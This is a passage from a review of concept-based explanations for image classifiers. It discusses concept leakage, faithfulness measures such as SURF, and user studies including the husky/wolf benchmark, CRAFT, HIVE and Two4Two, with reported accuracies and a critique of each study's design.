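| Srivastava and colleagues | 5 | Average concepts per class |
| *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations* | Mostly 8 or fewer | Concepts in one of many explanations of an image |

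Only the first row comes from a test of people using the explanations. A designer who cites 32 as a safe limit should at least check that it covers everything the reader has to look through.

### Concept values that carry more than their names

The methods may differ less with long lists because of leakage, in which the concept values of a bottleneck model carry information that the concept names don't describe. For example, a bird model might give "red wing" a value of 0.91 for one species and 0.94 for another. Both values mean that the wing is red, but the final layer can use the difference to distinguish the species. Someone who reads only "red wing" in the explanation would not know that the difference was used.

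Srivastava and colleagues proved that, with enough concepts, leakage can make the names irrelevant. Take a network with d internal values and replace its trained concept layer with k random mixtures of those values. A final layer that sees only the mixtures can approximate any linear classifier built on the original values, with an expected squared error of at most

λ_max × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖²

if k is less than d, and zero otherwise. Here w contains the weights of the classifier to be imitated, and λ_max is the largest variance of the internal values in any direction. For a network with 512 internal values, 256 random "concepts" halve the bound and 512 reduce it to zero. This works because 512 random mixtures of 512 unknown numbers are almost certain to form a system of equations with exactly one solution. The final layer can thus recover everything the network knew. With five random concepts,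 the bound stays at 99% of its full size.

A large concept set can hide leakage, because the model stays accurate even if its concepts don't mean what their names suggest. Srivastava and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which randomly selected concepts approached the accuracy of carefully chosen ones as their number grew. A short list reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since five exact numbers can carry far more information than five yes-or-no answers. Leakage may also explain part of the advantage of unrestricted numbers in *UFO*, where Ramaswamy and colleagues suspected the values included information about other, unlabelled concepts.

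Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage directly with two scores from information theory. "Concepts-task leakage" measures unintended information about the final answer, and "interconcept leakage" measures unintended information about other concepts. Both scores strongly predicted how models behaved under interventions, and did so better than existing measures. Leakage should affect interventions because correcting the 0.94 for "red wing" to 1 removes the hidden clue to the species, so the output can get worse even though the user was right about the wing. Parisini and colleagues also found interconcept leakage in concept embedding models, which represent each concept with several numbers and leak information about the answer by design.

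### Right answer, wrong scores

Explanation correctness counts only the model's top answer, so it can miss a lot. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja propose a stricter measure, SURF, for methods that automatically discover concepts as directions in a network's internal space. SURF uses the arithmetic a reader would do, multiplying each concept's strength in the image by its stated importance and adding up the results. It then compares the sums with the model's scores for all classes. Some earlier measures used a more complicated calculation to get from concepts to output. One trained an additional network with about a million parameters, so its result could depend more on that network than on the explanation.

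To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja started with a perfect explanation, taken from the model's last layer. They replaced its importances with random numbers, and then replaced the concepts as well. A sound measure should give a worse score each time. One earlier measure still gave a perfect score with random importances because it did not use them. SURF's error in the class probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0 to 0.862 and then to 0.883. But the explanation with random importances still matched the model's top answer for 97.5% of images, so it would have scored nearly perfectly on explanation correctness alone.

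Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods on a network that recognises everyday objects, allowing each method five concepts per class.

| Method | Top answers matched | Error in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| C-SHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |

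With five concepts per class, four of the methods reproduced almost every top answer, but they lost information about how confident the model had been and which other classes had come close. That loss matters little to someone who wants to know why an app called a bird a robin, but it matters a lot to a developer looking for photos on which the model nearly failed. MCD and HU-MCD also did well partly because they define a concept broadly. Their concepts can span several directions, so each can hold more information than a single direction.

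Adding concepts did not always improve an explanation. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated, and the other four methods improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure. A longer formula is guaranteed to fit at least as well as a shorter one only if the method chooses its weights to reproduce the network's output. Most of these methods instead choose concepts that reconstruct the network's internal values. A designer can therefore shorten some explanations with almost no loss, but has to measure the loss for each method.

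Kumar and Ahuja distrust any measure based on deleting concepts and checking how the output changes. Deleting one concept may alter others, and it may produce internal values unlike those of any real image, so the network's response may mean little. The same objection applies to *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations*, which relies on erasing concepts. One of its three erasure procedures often changed the output of a VGG19 network even when it erased nothing, and the researchers stopped using that procedure for VGG19.

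### How much correctness people can do without

Baer and colleagues designed their heatmap experiment to test whether people predict less well as explanations become less correct. They preregistered the hypotheses, sample size and analysis before collecting data. Each curve contained a peak or valley that determined its class, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. The heatmap showed participants where to look, but they had to judge the shape themselves. To make the heatmap less correct, the researchers moved the highlighted region sideways until it overlapped with only 85%, 70% or 55% of the peak or valley.

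| Overlap | People | Prediction accuracy | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% ± 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% ± 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% ± 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% ± 12.5 | 2 |

Chance was 50%, and the figures after ± are standard deviations. Reducing overlap from 100% to 85% lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 14.8 to a rise of 1.7, so a small error in the explanation may not reduce accuracy at all or may reduce it quite a lot. Reducing overlap from 85% to 70% lowered accuracy by another 8.1 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 14.2. Accuracy barely changed from 70% to 55%, and the data rule out a further fall of 10 points or more.

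Baer and colleagues infer a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, but the results also fit a steady decline. The first two drops in the average were similar in size, and by 70% it was so close to chance that it had little room to fall further. The spread of scores also suggests that most people in the two lowest groups were guessing, since blind guessing on 20 curves would give a standard deviation of 11.2 points. Either way, losing 30 points of overlap removed most of what the explanation had contributed.

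Many participants didn't realise how little they understood. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although their group predicted barely better than chance. People who like a short explanation may also fail to notice that it is often wrong.

The percentages don't transfer directly to lists of concepts. An overlap of 85% means that every heatmap is slightly out of place, while an explanation correctness of 85% means that the formula gives the model's answer for 85% of photos and a different answer for the rest. Someone who applied such a formula without mistakes would predict 85% of the outputs, so each point of correctness lost would lower accuracy by one point. Real readers also make mistakes, and a shorter list helps only if it prevents enough of them to make up for its lower correctness. The curves were also an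 unusually hard case, because people had only the heatmap to guide them. With a photo of a bedroom, people can often see that an explanation is wrong and rely on the photo instead, so the same loss of correctness might reduce their accuracy less.

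## Do concepts help people predict a model better than attribution maps?

An attribution map marks where in an image a model found its evidence, but the viewer has to guess what the evidence was. Concepts are meant to identify it. Researchers seem to have used the same forward-prediction test for both kinds of explanation in only one benchmark. Concepts combined with heatmaps beat the best ordinary attribution map in one scenario and roughly matched it in another. In the third, people did better with no explanation.

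### What people learn from attribution maps

The benchmark comes from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk completed three sessions. In each, they studied five images with the model's output and, in most groups, an attribution map. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images, shown without maps so that the maps couldn't give away the answer. The five studied images stayed available, so nobody had to memorise them.

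There were three scenarios, each with two classes:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier relied on the background, so snow suggested a wolf and grass a husky. The idea comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, who deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did.
- **Leaves.** The classifier distinguished two plant families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape. The useful clues were finer, such as the veins and the edge of the leaf.
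- **Foxes.** A standard network, ResNet50, distinguished red foxes from kit foxes, which it often confuses.

In both animal scenarios, the model was wrong about half the images. Someone who ignored the model and correctly named every animal would therefore score 50%.

Colin and colleagues gathered data from 1,150 people and excluded anyone who failed a practice round, a quiz on the instructions or an attention check. This left 723 people across the three scenarios, or about 30 per group. One group saw no explanation. Another saw heatmaps of the regions that tend to draw people's attention, computed without the model, to test whether seeing any heatmap would make people try harder. The other six groups each saw maps from one attribution method.

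The researchers summarised the results in a utility score:

utility = accuracy with the explanation / accuracy without an explanation

With maps from Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarse, blurry patches, people in the husky scenario scored 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% in the three sessions, an average of 82.5%. People without an explanation scored 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%, an average of 61.6%. The utility of Grad-CAM is therefore 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34. A utility of 1 means that the explanation made no difference, and anything lower means that people did worse with it. (The formal definition is the area under a curve of such ratios, but dividing the averages reproduces the published scores to within about 0.01.)

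The table gives the average accuracy over the three sessions, with the published utility in brackets.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the model | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Saliency | 65.6% (1.06) | 84.8% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |
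| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | 83.4% (1.11) | 58.7% (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% (1.20) | 85.0% (1.13) | 55.6% (0.93) |
| Occlusion | 74.9% (1.22) | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% (1.34) | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |

Utility scores from different scenarios are hard to compare because the highest possible score differs. It equals 1 divided by the accuracy without an explanation. This gives a maximum of 1.62 for the huskies and 1.33 for the leaves, so the 1.13 for leaves is a better result than it looks.

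In the husky scenario, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad gave significantly better results than no explanation. For the leaves, Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did. No method helped with the foxes. Only SmoothGrad helped significantly in two scenarios, while plain Saliency had the lowest accuracy of the six for huskies and nearly the highest for leaves. Colin and colleagues suspect that how well a method works depends on the size of the feature. Grad-CAM's large patches suit a snowy background, and Saliency's fine speckles suit leaf veins. This makes it hard to choose a method, because someone who needs an explanation usually doesn't know in advance what kind of feature the model uses.

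Based on the published variance analysis, individuals' average scores within a group had an estimated standard deviation of about 14 points for huskies, 10 for leaves and 11 for foxes. Groups of 30 are therefore large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 points for huskies and 7 for leaves, but not much less.

### When the map is in view

*HIVE*, Kim and colleagues' framework, tests people while they can still see the explanation. It included 19 studies with 50 people each. In some of them, participants saw a photo with four heatmaps, one for each of four unnamed classes, and guessed which class the model had chosen. Chance accuracy was 25%. In the results, figures after ± are standard deviations across participants.

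| Heatmap and images | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 69.2% ± 32.3 | 53.6% ± 27.0 |
| BagNet, birds | 50.4% ± 32.8 | 30.0% ± 24.1 |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 48.0% ± 28.3 | 35.6% ± 24.1 |

The BagNet result is the most surprising, and it shows that an explanation can be exactly right about a model and still be of little use to a person. BagNet adds up the values in each class's heatmap and outputs the class with the highest total, so participants only had to find the reddest map. Yet when the model was wrong, they did no better than guessing. Kim and colleagues think the heatmaps for the model's leading classes look too similar.

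*HIVE* also tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, two models that compare parts of a photo with prototypes, which are small patches from training images. Of the explanations in these studies, prototypes are the most like unnamed concepts. For birds that the model had classified correctly, people picked the right class from four options 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree.

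Each method explained a different model, so this isn't a clean comparison between heatmaps and patches. Kim and colleagues also simplified the prototype explanations after pilot studies. Colin and colleagues object to the simplification because complexity is part of what such a test should measure. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that *HIVE* hid the prototypes' activation values and sorted the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models work.

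Participants rated how similar each ProtoTree prototype was to the matching part of the photo, and their ratings correlated at only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores. The ratings and the scores apparently depended on different features of the same patches, a problem that could affect any explanation made of image patches.

### Where the model looks and what it sees there

Colin and colleagues tested three explanations for why the maps didn't help people with the foxes. The first was that the maps were wrong about the model. They tested this with Deletion, which removes the pixels a map ranks highest and measures how far the class score falls. Maps that scored better on Deletion were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful.

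This seems to conflict with Baer and colleagues' experiment, in which people made worse predictions when the highlighted region moved away from the real evidence. But that experiment changed only the highlight's position, while real attribution methods also differ in how coarse and legible their maps are. Deletion is also an imperfect measure of correctness, since a photo with missing pixels is unlike the photos the model learned from. Correctness can matter a great deal even if Deletion measures it poorly.

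The second explanation was that the maps were too complicated. The researchers estimated complexity from how well each map compressed as a JPEG file, and found at most a weak link with utility.

The third did better. They used an automatic measure of visual similarity to compare the regions that the maps highlighted for the two classes. The more alike these regions looked, the less the maps helped, and the regions looked most alike for the foxes. Location is nearly enough to give the answer when the evidence is snow or grass, but a map that highlights a fox's ear doesn't show whether the model responds to the ear's width, point or colour.

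This account is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation uses six methods in each of three scenarios, so any other difference between the fox scenario and the other two could produce a similar pattern. A better test is to show people which features the model uses as well as where they are in the image, and check whether people can then predict the model's output on the foxes.

### How CRAFT finds its concepts

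*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), whose team included several of the benchmark's creators, introduced a method to do this without concept labels. To explain a class, the method collects images that the model assigns to that class, correctly or not, and cuts random crops from them. It resizes each crop, runs it through the network up to a chosen layer and records the internal values, which must be zero or positive. With n crops and p values for each crop, these form a table A with n rows and p columns.

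The method then looks for a small number of patterns that can be added together to rebuild every row of A. This is non-negative matrix factorisation:

A ≈ UWᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W

Each column of W is a concept activation vector, though it comes from the model's own data rather than labelled photos. Each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one crop. The fitting procedure minimises the squared difference between A and UWᵀ. If one concept has the pattern (2, 0, 1) and another has (0, 1, 1), a crop with the internal values (4, 3, 5) contains 2 units of the first and 3 of the second, since 2 × (2, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1) = (4, 3, 5). Because the numbers can't be negative, concepts are only ever added together to describe a crop. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts in all their experiments.

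Some concepts mix different things, because later layers tend to merge what belongs to the same class. For these, the method takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and repeats the factorisation at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into smaller ones.

The next step is to rank the concepts by their effect on the output. The method multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the internal values, and runs the rest of the network to see how the class score Y changes. It does this many times and computes a total Sobol index for each concept:

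Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all random numbers except mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Here mᵢ is the random number for concept i. The concept's index is the average share of the variance in Y that remains when only mᵢ varies. For example, if Y = 3m₁ + m₂, the first concept accounts for 9 times as much variance as the second, so their indices are 0.9 and 0.1. When concepts affect the output jointly, each one's index includes the joint effect, so the indices can add up to more than 1.

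To explain a new image, the method keeps W fixed and works out how much of each concept the image contains. It then calculates how these amounts depend on the pixels, which gives a heatmap for each concept. In one example, a network mistook an astronaut on the Moon for a shovel. The researchers describe the two most influential concepts as "dirt" and "ski pants". The heatmaps located "dirt" on the lunar soil and "ski pants" on the astronaut's legs. Photos of shovels often show people clearing snow, which would explain why the network associates ski pants with shovels.

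### The comparison with attribution maps

Fel and colleagues tested three concept-based explanations on the benchmark. The first came from ACE, an older method that cuts images into segments and groups similar ones. The second showed CRAFT's concepts only as image crops, and the third was the full version of CRAFT, which adds heatmaps. The table compares them with the best attribution map in each scenario. It lists the numbers of people for huskies, leaves and foxes, in that order.

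| Explanation | People | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 30 each | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best attribution map | About 30 each | 82.5% (1.34, Grad-CAM) | 85.0% (1.13, SmoothGrad) | 60.0% (1.00, Saliency) |
| ACE | 22, 24, 31 | 71.0% (1.15) | 78.6% (1.05) | 47.0% (0.78) |
| CRAFT, crops only | 22, 31, 26 | 84.8% (1.38) | 84.6% (1.12) | 52.8% (0.88) |
| CRAFT, crops and heatmaps | 32, 32, 22 | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |

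The published group sizes for huskies add up to 76, but the paper gives the total as 84. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that appeared online in 2025, reprints the results unchanged.

The paper's abstract reports a significant improvement in two of the three scenarios, which is fair if the comparison is with no explanation. Compared with the best attribution map, the full version of CRAFT has a clear lead only for the huskies, where it is 12 points ahead of Grad-CAM, or about 3.3 standard errors using the standard deviation estimated earlier. For the leaves, its lead over SmoothGrad is 1.1 points, or 0.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

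Crops without heatmaps were not clearly better than the best attribution map in either scenario. They scored 2.4 points above Grad-CAM for the huskies, or 0.6 standard errors, and slightly below SmoothGrad for the leaves. Adding CRAFT's heatmaps raised accuracy for the huskies by 9.6 points, about 2.4 standard errors. So the most successful concept-based explanation on this benchmark combined concepts with attribution maps.

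Comparing CRAFT with the best of six maps is a little unfair to CRAFT, because nobody knows beforehand which map will be best. The six maps averaged 72.3% for the huskies, 12.5 points below the crops alone, and 83.0% for the leaves, only 1.6 points below. CRAFT would therefore have been a good choice for someone who didn't know the results, at least in these two scenarios. This doesn't hold for concept methods in general, since ACE did worse than the average map in all three scenarios.

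Fel and colleagues recruited new participants only for the concept groups and took the results for maps and for no explanation from the earlier experiment. They also required 5,000 completed jobs on Mechanical Turk, whereas Colin and colleagues had mentioned 10,000. Participants were therefore not randomly assigned to maps or concepts, so part of any difference in results may come from differences between the people in each group.

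The crops also come from many images that the model assigned to the class, so participants who saw them glimpsed far more than the 15 images that the other groups studied. Some of the benefit may come from these additional examples rather than from sorting them into concepts. A group that saw random crops from each class would have settled this, as the unrelated heatmaps did for attribution maps.

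### Why the foxes remained unpredictable

With the foxes, people who saw the full version of CRAFT scored 7.8 points below those who saw no explanation, and people who saw ACE scored 12.9 points below. These gaps are about 2.5 and 4.5 standard errors. The difference in recruitment may account for some of this, but the explanations may well have lowered scores.

People without an explanation did learn something, averaging 59.9%, well above the 50% they would get by guessing or by naming the animal. The two CRAFT groups and the ACE group scored between 47% and 53%. The crops may have drawn participants' attention to ears, fur and faces, so that they went back to judging which fox was in the photo. That strategy would score only 50% here, because the model was wrong half of the time. In the apartment-price experiments, visible weights similarly seemed to distract people from an unusual apartment.

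The result is also evidence against the theory that people only lacked information about what the model sees, because CRAFT was supposed to provide that information and didn't help. The theory could still be right if image crops are too vague. A crop of an ear shows that ears matter, but not whether their width, pointedness or colour matters, and a heatmap has the same ambiguity. The words "wide ears" would resolve it, but no group in the experiment saw any words, so this explanation is still a guess.

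Another possibility is that the model follows no rule simple enough to learn from 15 images. The researchers chose two classes that the model often mixes up, and its outputs for them could depend on many weak clues. A short list of concepts would then describe the model badly, and a long one would be hard to learn. Fel's thesis also considers changing the model instead of the explanation, by training it to rely on the same parts of an image as people do.

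### How crops differ from named concepts with weights

CRAFT's concepts have no names, unlike the grass, sky and wall that people used to predict "golf course". Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some are hard to label and that people may see in them what they expect to see. In a separate experiment, they showed 73 volunteers five crops, four from one concept and one from another concept of the same class, and asked them to pick the odd one out. Machine-learning experts got 70.2% right and other people 61.1%, compared with 20% by guessing. Splitting concepts into smaller ones raised these figures to 74.8% and 67.0%, though only the non-experts' increase was significant. Most concepts therefore looked coherent to most people, but mistakes were common.

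A Sobol index is also never negative, so unlike a weight in the golf-course formula, it doesn't show whether a concept counts for or against the class. Participants had no formula to add up and had to form their own idea of the rule, which makes the benchmark a better test of forward prediction than the ticking experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

The benchmark provides little evidence about how many concepts people can use. CRAFT extracted 25 per class, but Fel and colleagues don't state how many their participants saw. The examples in their paper usually show three or four, and six for "chain saw". The experiment didn't deliberately vary the number between groups. The scenario with the best result, 94.5% accuracy, also required hardly any concepts, because anyone who noticed the snow and the grass knew most of the rule. That result therefore doesn't show whether people can use 2 concepts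 or 20.

### A newer version of the benchmark

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of test with 465 participants. They kept the huskies and foxes but replaced the leaves with otters and beavers.

Their method starts with the values that the network's final step combines into class scores. For each image, it adds up these values' contributions, largest first, until the total gives the same output as the full model. This usually takes very few values, with a median of one for a ResNet, three and four for two other networks, and seven for a fourth. To find out what a value responds to, the method blurs part of the image and marks that region in the explanation if the value crosses a threshold. The explanation again combines concepts with a heatmap, and the method uses Grad-CAM to decide where to start blurring.

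VisionLogic scored significantly higher than ACE and CRAFT for the huskies and for the otters and beavers. For the foxes, people again did best without an explanation. The study compares different methods of finding concepts, so it can't show whether any of them is better than an ordinary attribution map.

The utility score depends heavily on how well the group without explanations does. In the new study, that group averaged 68.2% for the huskies, compared with 61.6% before. People who saw ACE scored about the same in both studies (68.7% in the new one and 71.0% before), but ACE's utility fell from 1.15 to 1.01, mostly because the group without explanations did better.

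The change was larger for the foxes, where people without an explanation averaged 85.7%, up from 59.9%. The images or the model must have been much easier to predict this time. From that baseline, even perfect predictions would give a utility of only 1.17, so this second failure is weaker evidence about explanations than the first.

### The comparison nobody has made

These experiments don't include the most obvious test, which would show some people named concepts and others attribution maps for the same model and images, and vary the number of concepts. The ticking experiment had no maps, and the benchmark had no named concepts. Several recent studies come close to running this test.

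*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) produces roughly the material needed to test whether concepts help people predict a model better than attribution maps. A language model lists visible attributes of each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. Another model finds them in the images, and the method turns each into a concept activation vector and a heatmap. In the main user test, 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five options. They were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx, 58.5% with ACE and 34.3% with MCD, another automatic method. This shows that people could recognise the concepts, but they didn't predict any outputs, so it doesn't show that they could use the concepts to predict the model.

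Elisha and colleagues compared ConEx with ordinary attribution maps using only automated measures. On the Deletion measure, ConEx beat the best of eight maps by about one point out of 100 for a ResNet50 on ImageNet. Colin and colleagues found that this measure doesn't track usefulness to people, so this small lead is no reason to expect that ConEx helps people predict the model better.

*FaCT* (2025) collected 38 complete responses to a survey in which people judged how interpretable concepts were. For each concept, participants saw the ten images in which it was strongest, with or without heatmaps. This design could show whether heatmaps make a concept clearer, but participants again did not predict a model's output.

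Two other studies did ask for predictions. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) showed people an image whose regions had positive or negative scores for a class such as "space shuttle", and asked them to predict the model's output from the scores. The researchers included a counter-intuitive explanation to make sure that people used the explanation and not their own impression of the photo. But participants could see the scores as they made their predictions, so the task was closer to reading off an answer than to learning how a model behaves.

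*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. People first classified each text unaided, then predicted the model's output with an explanation from one method. Since the explanation always came second, people may have improved partly because they had already read the text. Colin and colleagues had put different people in each group to avoid this problem.

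Some of the gap may exist because researchers overlooked earlier work. *ConSim* (2025) reported no known earlier study that had tested concept-based explanations by forward prediction, although the CRAFT experiment had done so. *ConSim* used language models as participants, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulated users can bypass the explanation.

The benchmark's design would suit that experiment. Some groups would study the images with no explanation or with an attribution map. Others would study them with 4, 8, 16 or 32 named concepts, and each list would be tested with and without heatmaps. Everyone would then predict new outputs without seeing the explanation. If people vary as much as they did in the husky scenario, the researchers would need about 130 people per group, around four times as many as in the existing studies, to have an 80% chance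 of detecting a five-point difference.

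## Can people tell which features a model relies on?

People can predict a model's output well without knowing everything that influences it. Suppose a classifier tells two animals apart mainly by their legs and slightly by their colour. Someone who has noticed only the legs will predict nearly every output correctly, so missing the colour would barely lower their score on a forward-prediction test. But if the reliance on colour is a bias, a developer may need to know about it. In several experiments, researchers therefore ask people directly which features matter to the model. The researchers know the answer because they built the bias into the training images and checked that the model had learned it.

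### Picture or caption

Kim and colleagues tested this in the paper that introduced TCAV, but they showed participants attribution maps, not concepts. They trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photos with a word written at the bottom. In one training set the word always named the object, and in another it was always random. They then tested each network on photos without captions, and any network that still did well must have been using the picture.

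Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk each completed six tasks about one of two networks. In each task, they saw four photos with attribution maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 300 answers, the standard error is about 3 points, so this result is consistent with guessing. Participants were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

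TCAV scores for the same networks closely matched the right answers, but the participants never saw the scores. The experiment therefore shows that people struggled to read these maps, but not that they would do better with concepts. Showing them the scores would have reduced the task to picking the higher number. Kim and colleagues had also already chosen the two concepts worth comparing, which is the hard part when nobody knows what a model has learned.

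### Two artificial animals

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, showed people concepts and compared them with two alternatives. The images show two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of four blocks for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is moved inwards in Peeky and outwards in Stretchy. On a scale from 0 to 1, Peeky's legs are at 0.52 or below and Stretchy's are at 0.48 or above, so legs between 0.48 and 0.52 could belong to either animal.

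In that narrow range, the researchers made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue, so the model could use colour to help tell them apart. They also made most Peekies cubic and most Stretchies round, but only where the legs already identified the animal. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the type of animal.

The researchers changed one attribute at a time and recorded the model's score to find out what the model had learned. R² is the share of the variation in the model's score that a straight-line relationship with the attribute explains.

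| Attribute | Outputs that flipped | R² | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 | Relevant |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.751 | Relevant |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 | Relevant |
| Bending (part of posture) | 3.6% | 0.000 | Irrelevant |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 | Irrelevant |

The last two attributes count as irrelevant because they raise or lower the score at random, whereas rounder blocks tend to push it in one direction. But changing the animal's posture flipped the output almost as often as changing the shape of its blocks, so a participant could reasonably call posture relevant and still be marked wrong.

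Sixt and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to three groups of 80. Everyone saw 50 images in ten rows of five, but the images differed:

- **Image grid.** The images were sorted by the model's score into five columns, from "very certain for Peeky" through "unsure" to "very certain for Stretchy".
- **Counterfactual images.** Each row showed one animal altered step by step so that the model's score rose or fell.
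- **Concepts.** Each row showed five images in which one automatically found concept was present, with the matching regions highlighted.

The counterfactual images were possible because the model was an invertible network, meaning that its steps can run backwards. The network turns an image x into internal values φ(x), and a weight vector w turns these into the score. Adding a multiple of w to the internal values and running the network backwards gives a new image:

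x′ = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + αw)

The model's score for x′ differs from its score for x by α‖w‖², so the researchers could choose the size of the change exactly.

Participants watched three tutorial videos and took several comprehension tests, then marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the model and explained why. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding.

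| Explanation | People | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image grid | 71 | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Counterfactual images | 62 | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

(The paper's text gives 31.7% as the overall figure for concepts, but the five attributes average 32.2%.)

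People did clearly better with the grid than with the concepts, as the researchers had predicted in their preregistration. The researchers had also expected people to do better with counterfactual images than with the grid, but the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.44). Counterfactual images helped more people find the colour bias, which only 59% found with the grid, but also led more people to call the background relevant. The altered images had slightly different backgrounds, and 12 of the 21 people who mentioned this change took it as a sign that the background mattered.

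*Two4Two (2021)*, which introduced the animals, reported a similar result with example images. Of 30 people, 83% found the main feature but only 43% found the colour bias. Example images seem to convey a model's main rule well but a weak bias much less well.

### Why the concepts did so badly

Participants would have scored 50% by guessing and 60% by calling every attribute relevant. The concept group scored below 50% on all five attributes. Only 32% of them said the animal's colour was relevant, while 81% said the background was, although the model did not use it consistently. The explanations seem to have misled people, since confusion alone would have left their scores near 50%.

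The written answers suggest how. Thirty-eight participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. One said that if the legs mattered, the highlighting should cover only the legs and spine, but it covered at least the whole animal every time. Another saw rows in which the animal was highlighted without its background, and couldn't tell whether the reason was colour, shape or rotation. Highlighting can't separate these attributes because they occupy the same pixels. Sixt and colleagues designed the animals so that these attributes would overlap, as they often do in real photos.

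The concepts shown were also weak. The researchers split the network's internal values into ten components and showed the five that correlated most with the model's score. Those correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.34, so each component accounted for 4% to 12% of the variation in the score. Together, the five would account for at most about half of it if they were uncorrelated with each other. None had a name, and there is no sign that any corresponded to a concept such as "leg position" or "colour".

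Unlike CRAFT's concepts, these components could cancel each other out because this network's internal values could be negative, and such components are usually harder to interpret. The correlations were weak, so the researchers also didn't label the concept rows as evidence for Peeky or Stretchy, which left that group without the information that made the grid useful.

The study is therefore good evidence against showing people unnamed, weakly related components. It provides little evidence about a list on which "leg position" has a large weight, and people would probably have done far better with such a list.

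### Four labelled concepts and a known cue

An experiment with stronger concepts had the opposite result. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, trained one image classifier to rely on a thick black border in some classes and another to ignore it. They told participants about the border and asked whether it had affected the output. Each of the 125 participants saw 14 explanations of one kind, seven from each model.

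The concept-based explanation showed the four concepts that contributed most to the output, each with a heatmap, example images and a short label. A program suggested the labels, and the researchers edited them where they thought it necessary.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Rated clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 70.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 64.9% |
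| Four labelled concepts | 80.9% | 64.1% |

The first four rows are attribution maps, and guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants who saw concepts scored 17 points higher than those who saw Grad-CAM, a difference of about 3.6 standard errors. Yet participants rated the concepts least clear, and those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident despite doing barely better than chance. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen a less effective explanation.

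The concepts had several advantages that they may not have in practice. Participants knew which cue to look for, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge, and a label that mentioned the border would nearly have revealed the answer. The first model also relied heavily on the border. Its score for the chosen class fell by 31% on average when the researchers cropped the border out. A weaker cue might not rank in the top four. In the same layer of a similar network, it took the 58 most important of 512 filters (units that each respond to one kind of pattern) to cover 85% of the evidence for a typical output.

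### Cues that nobody has mentioned

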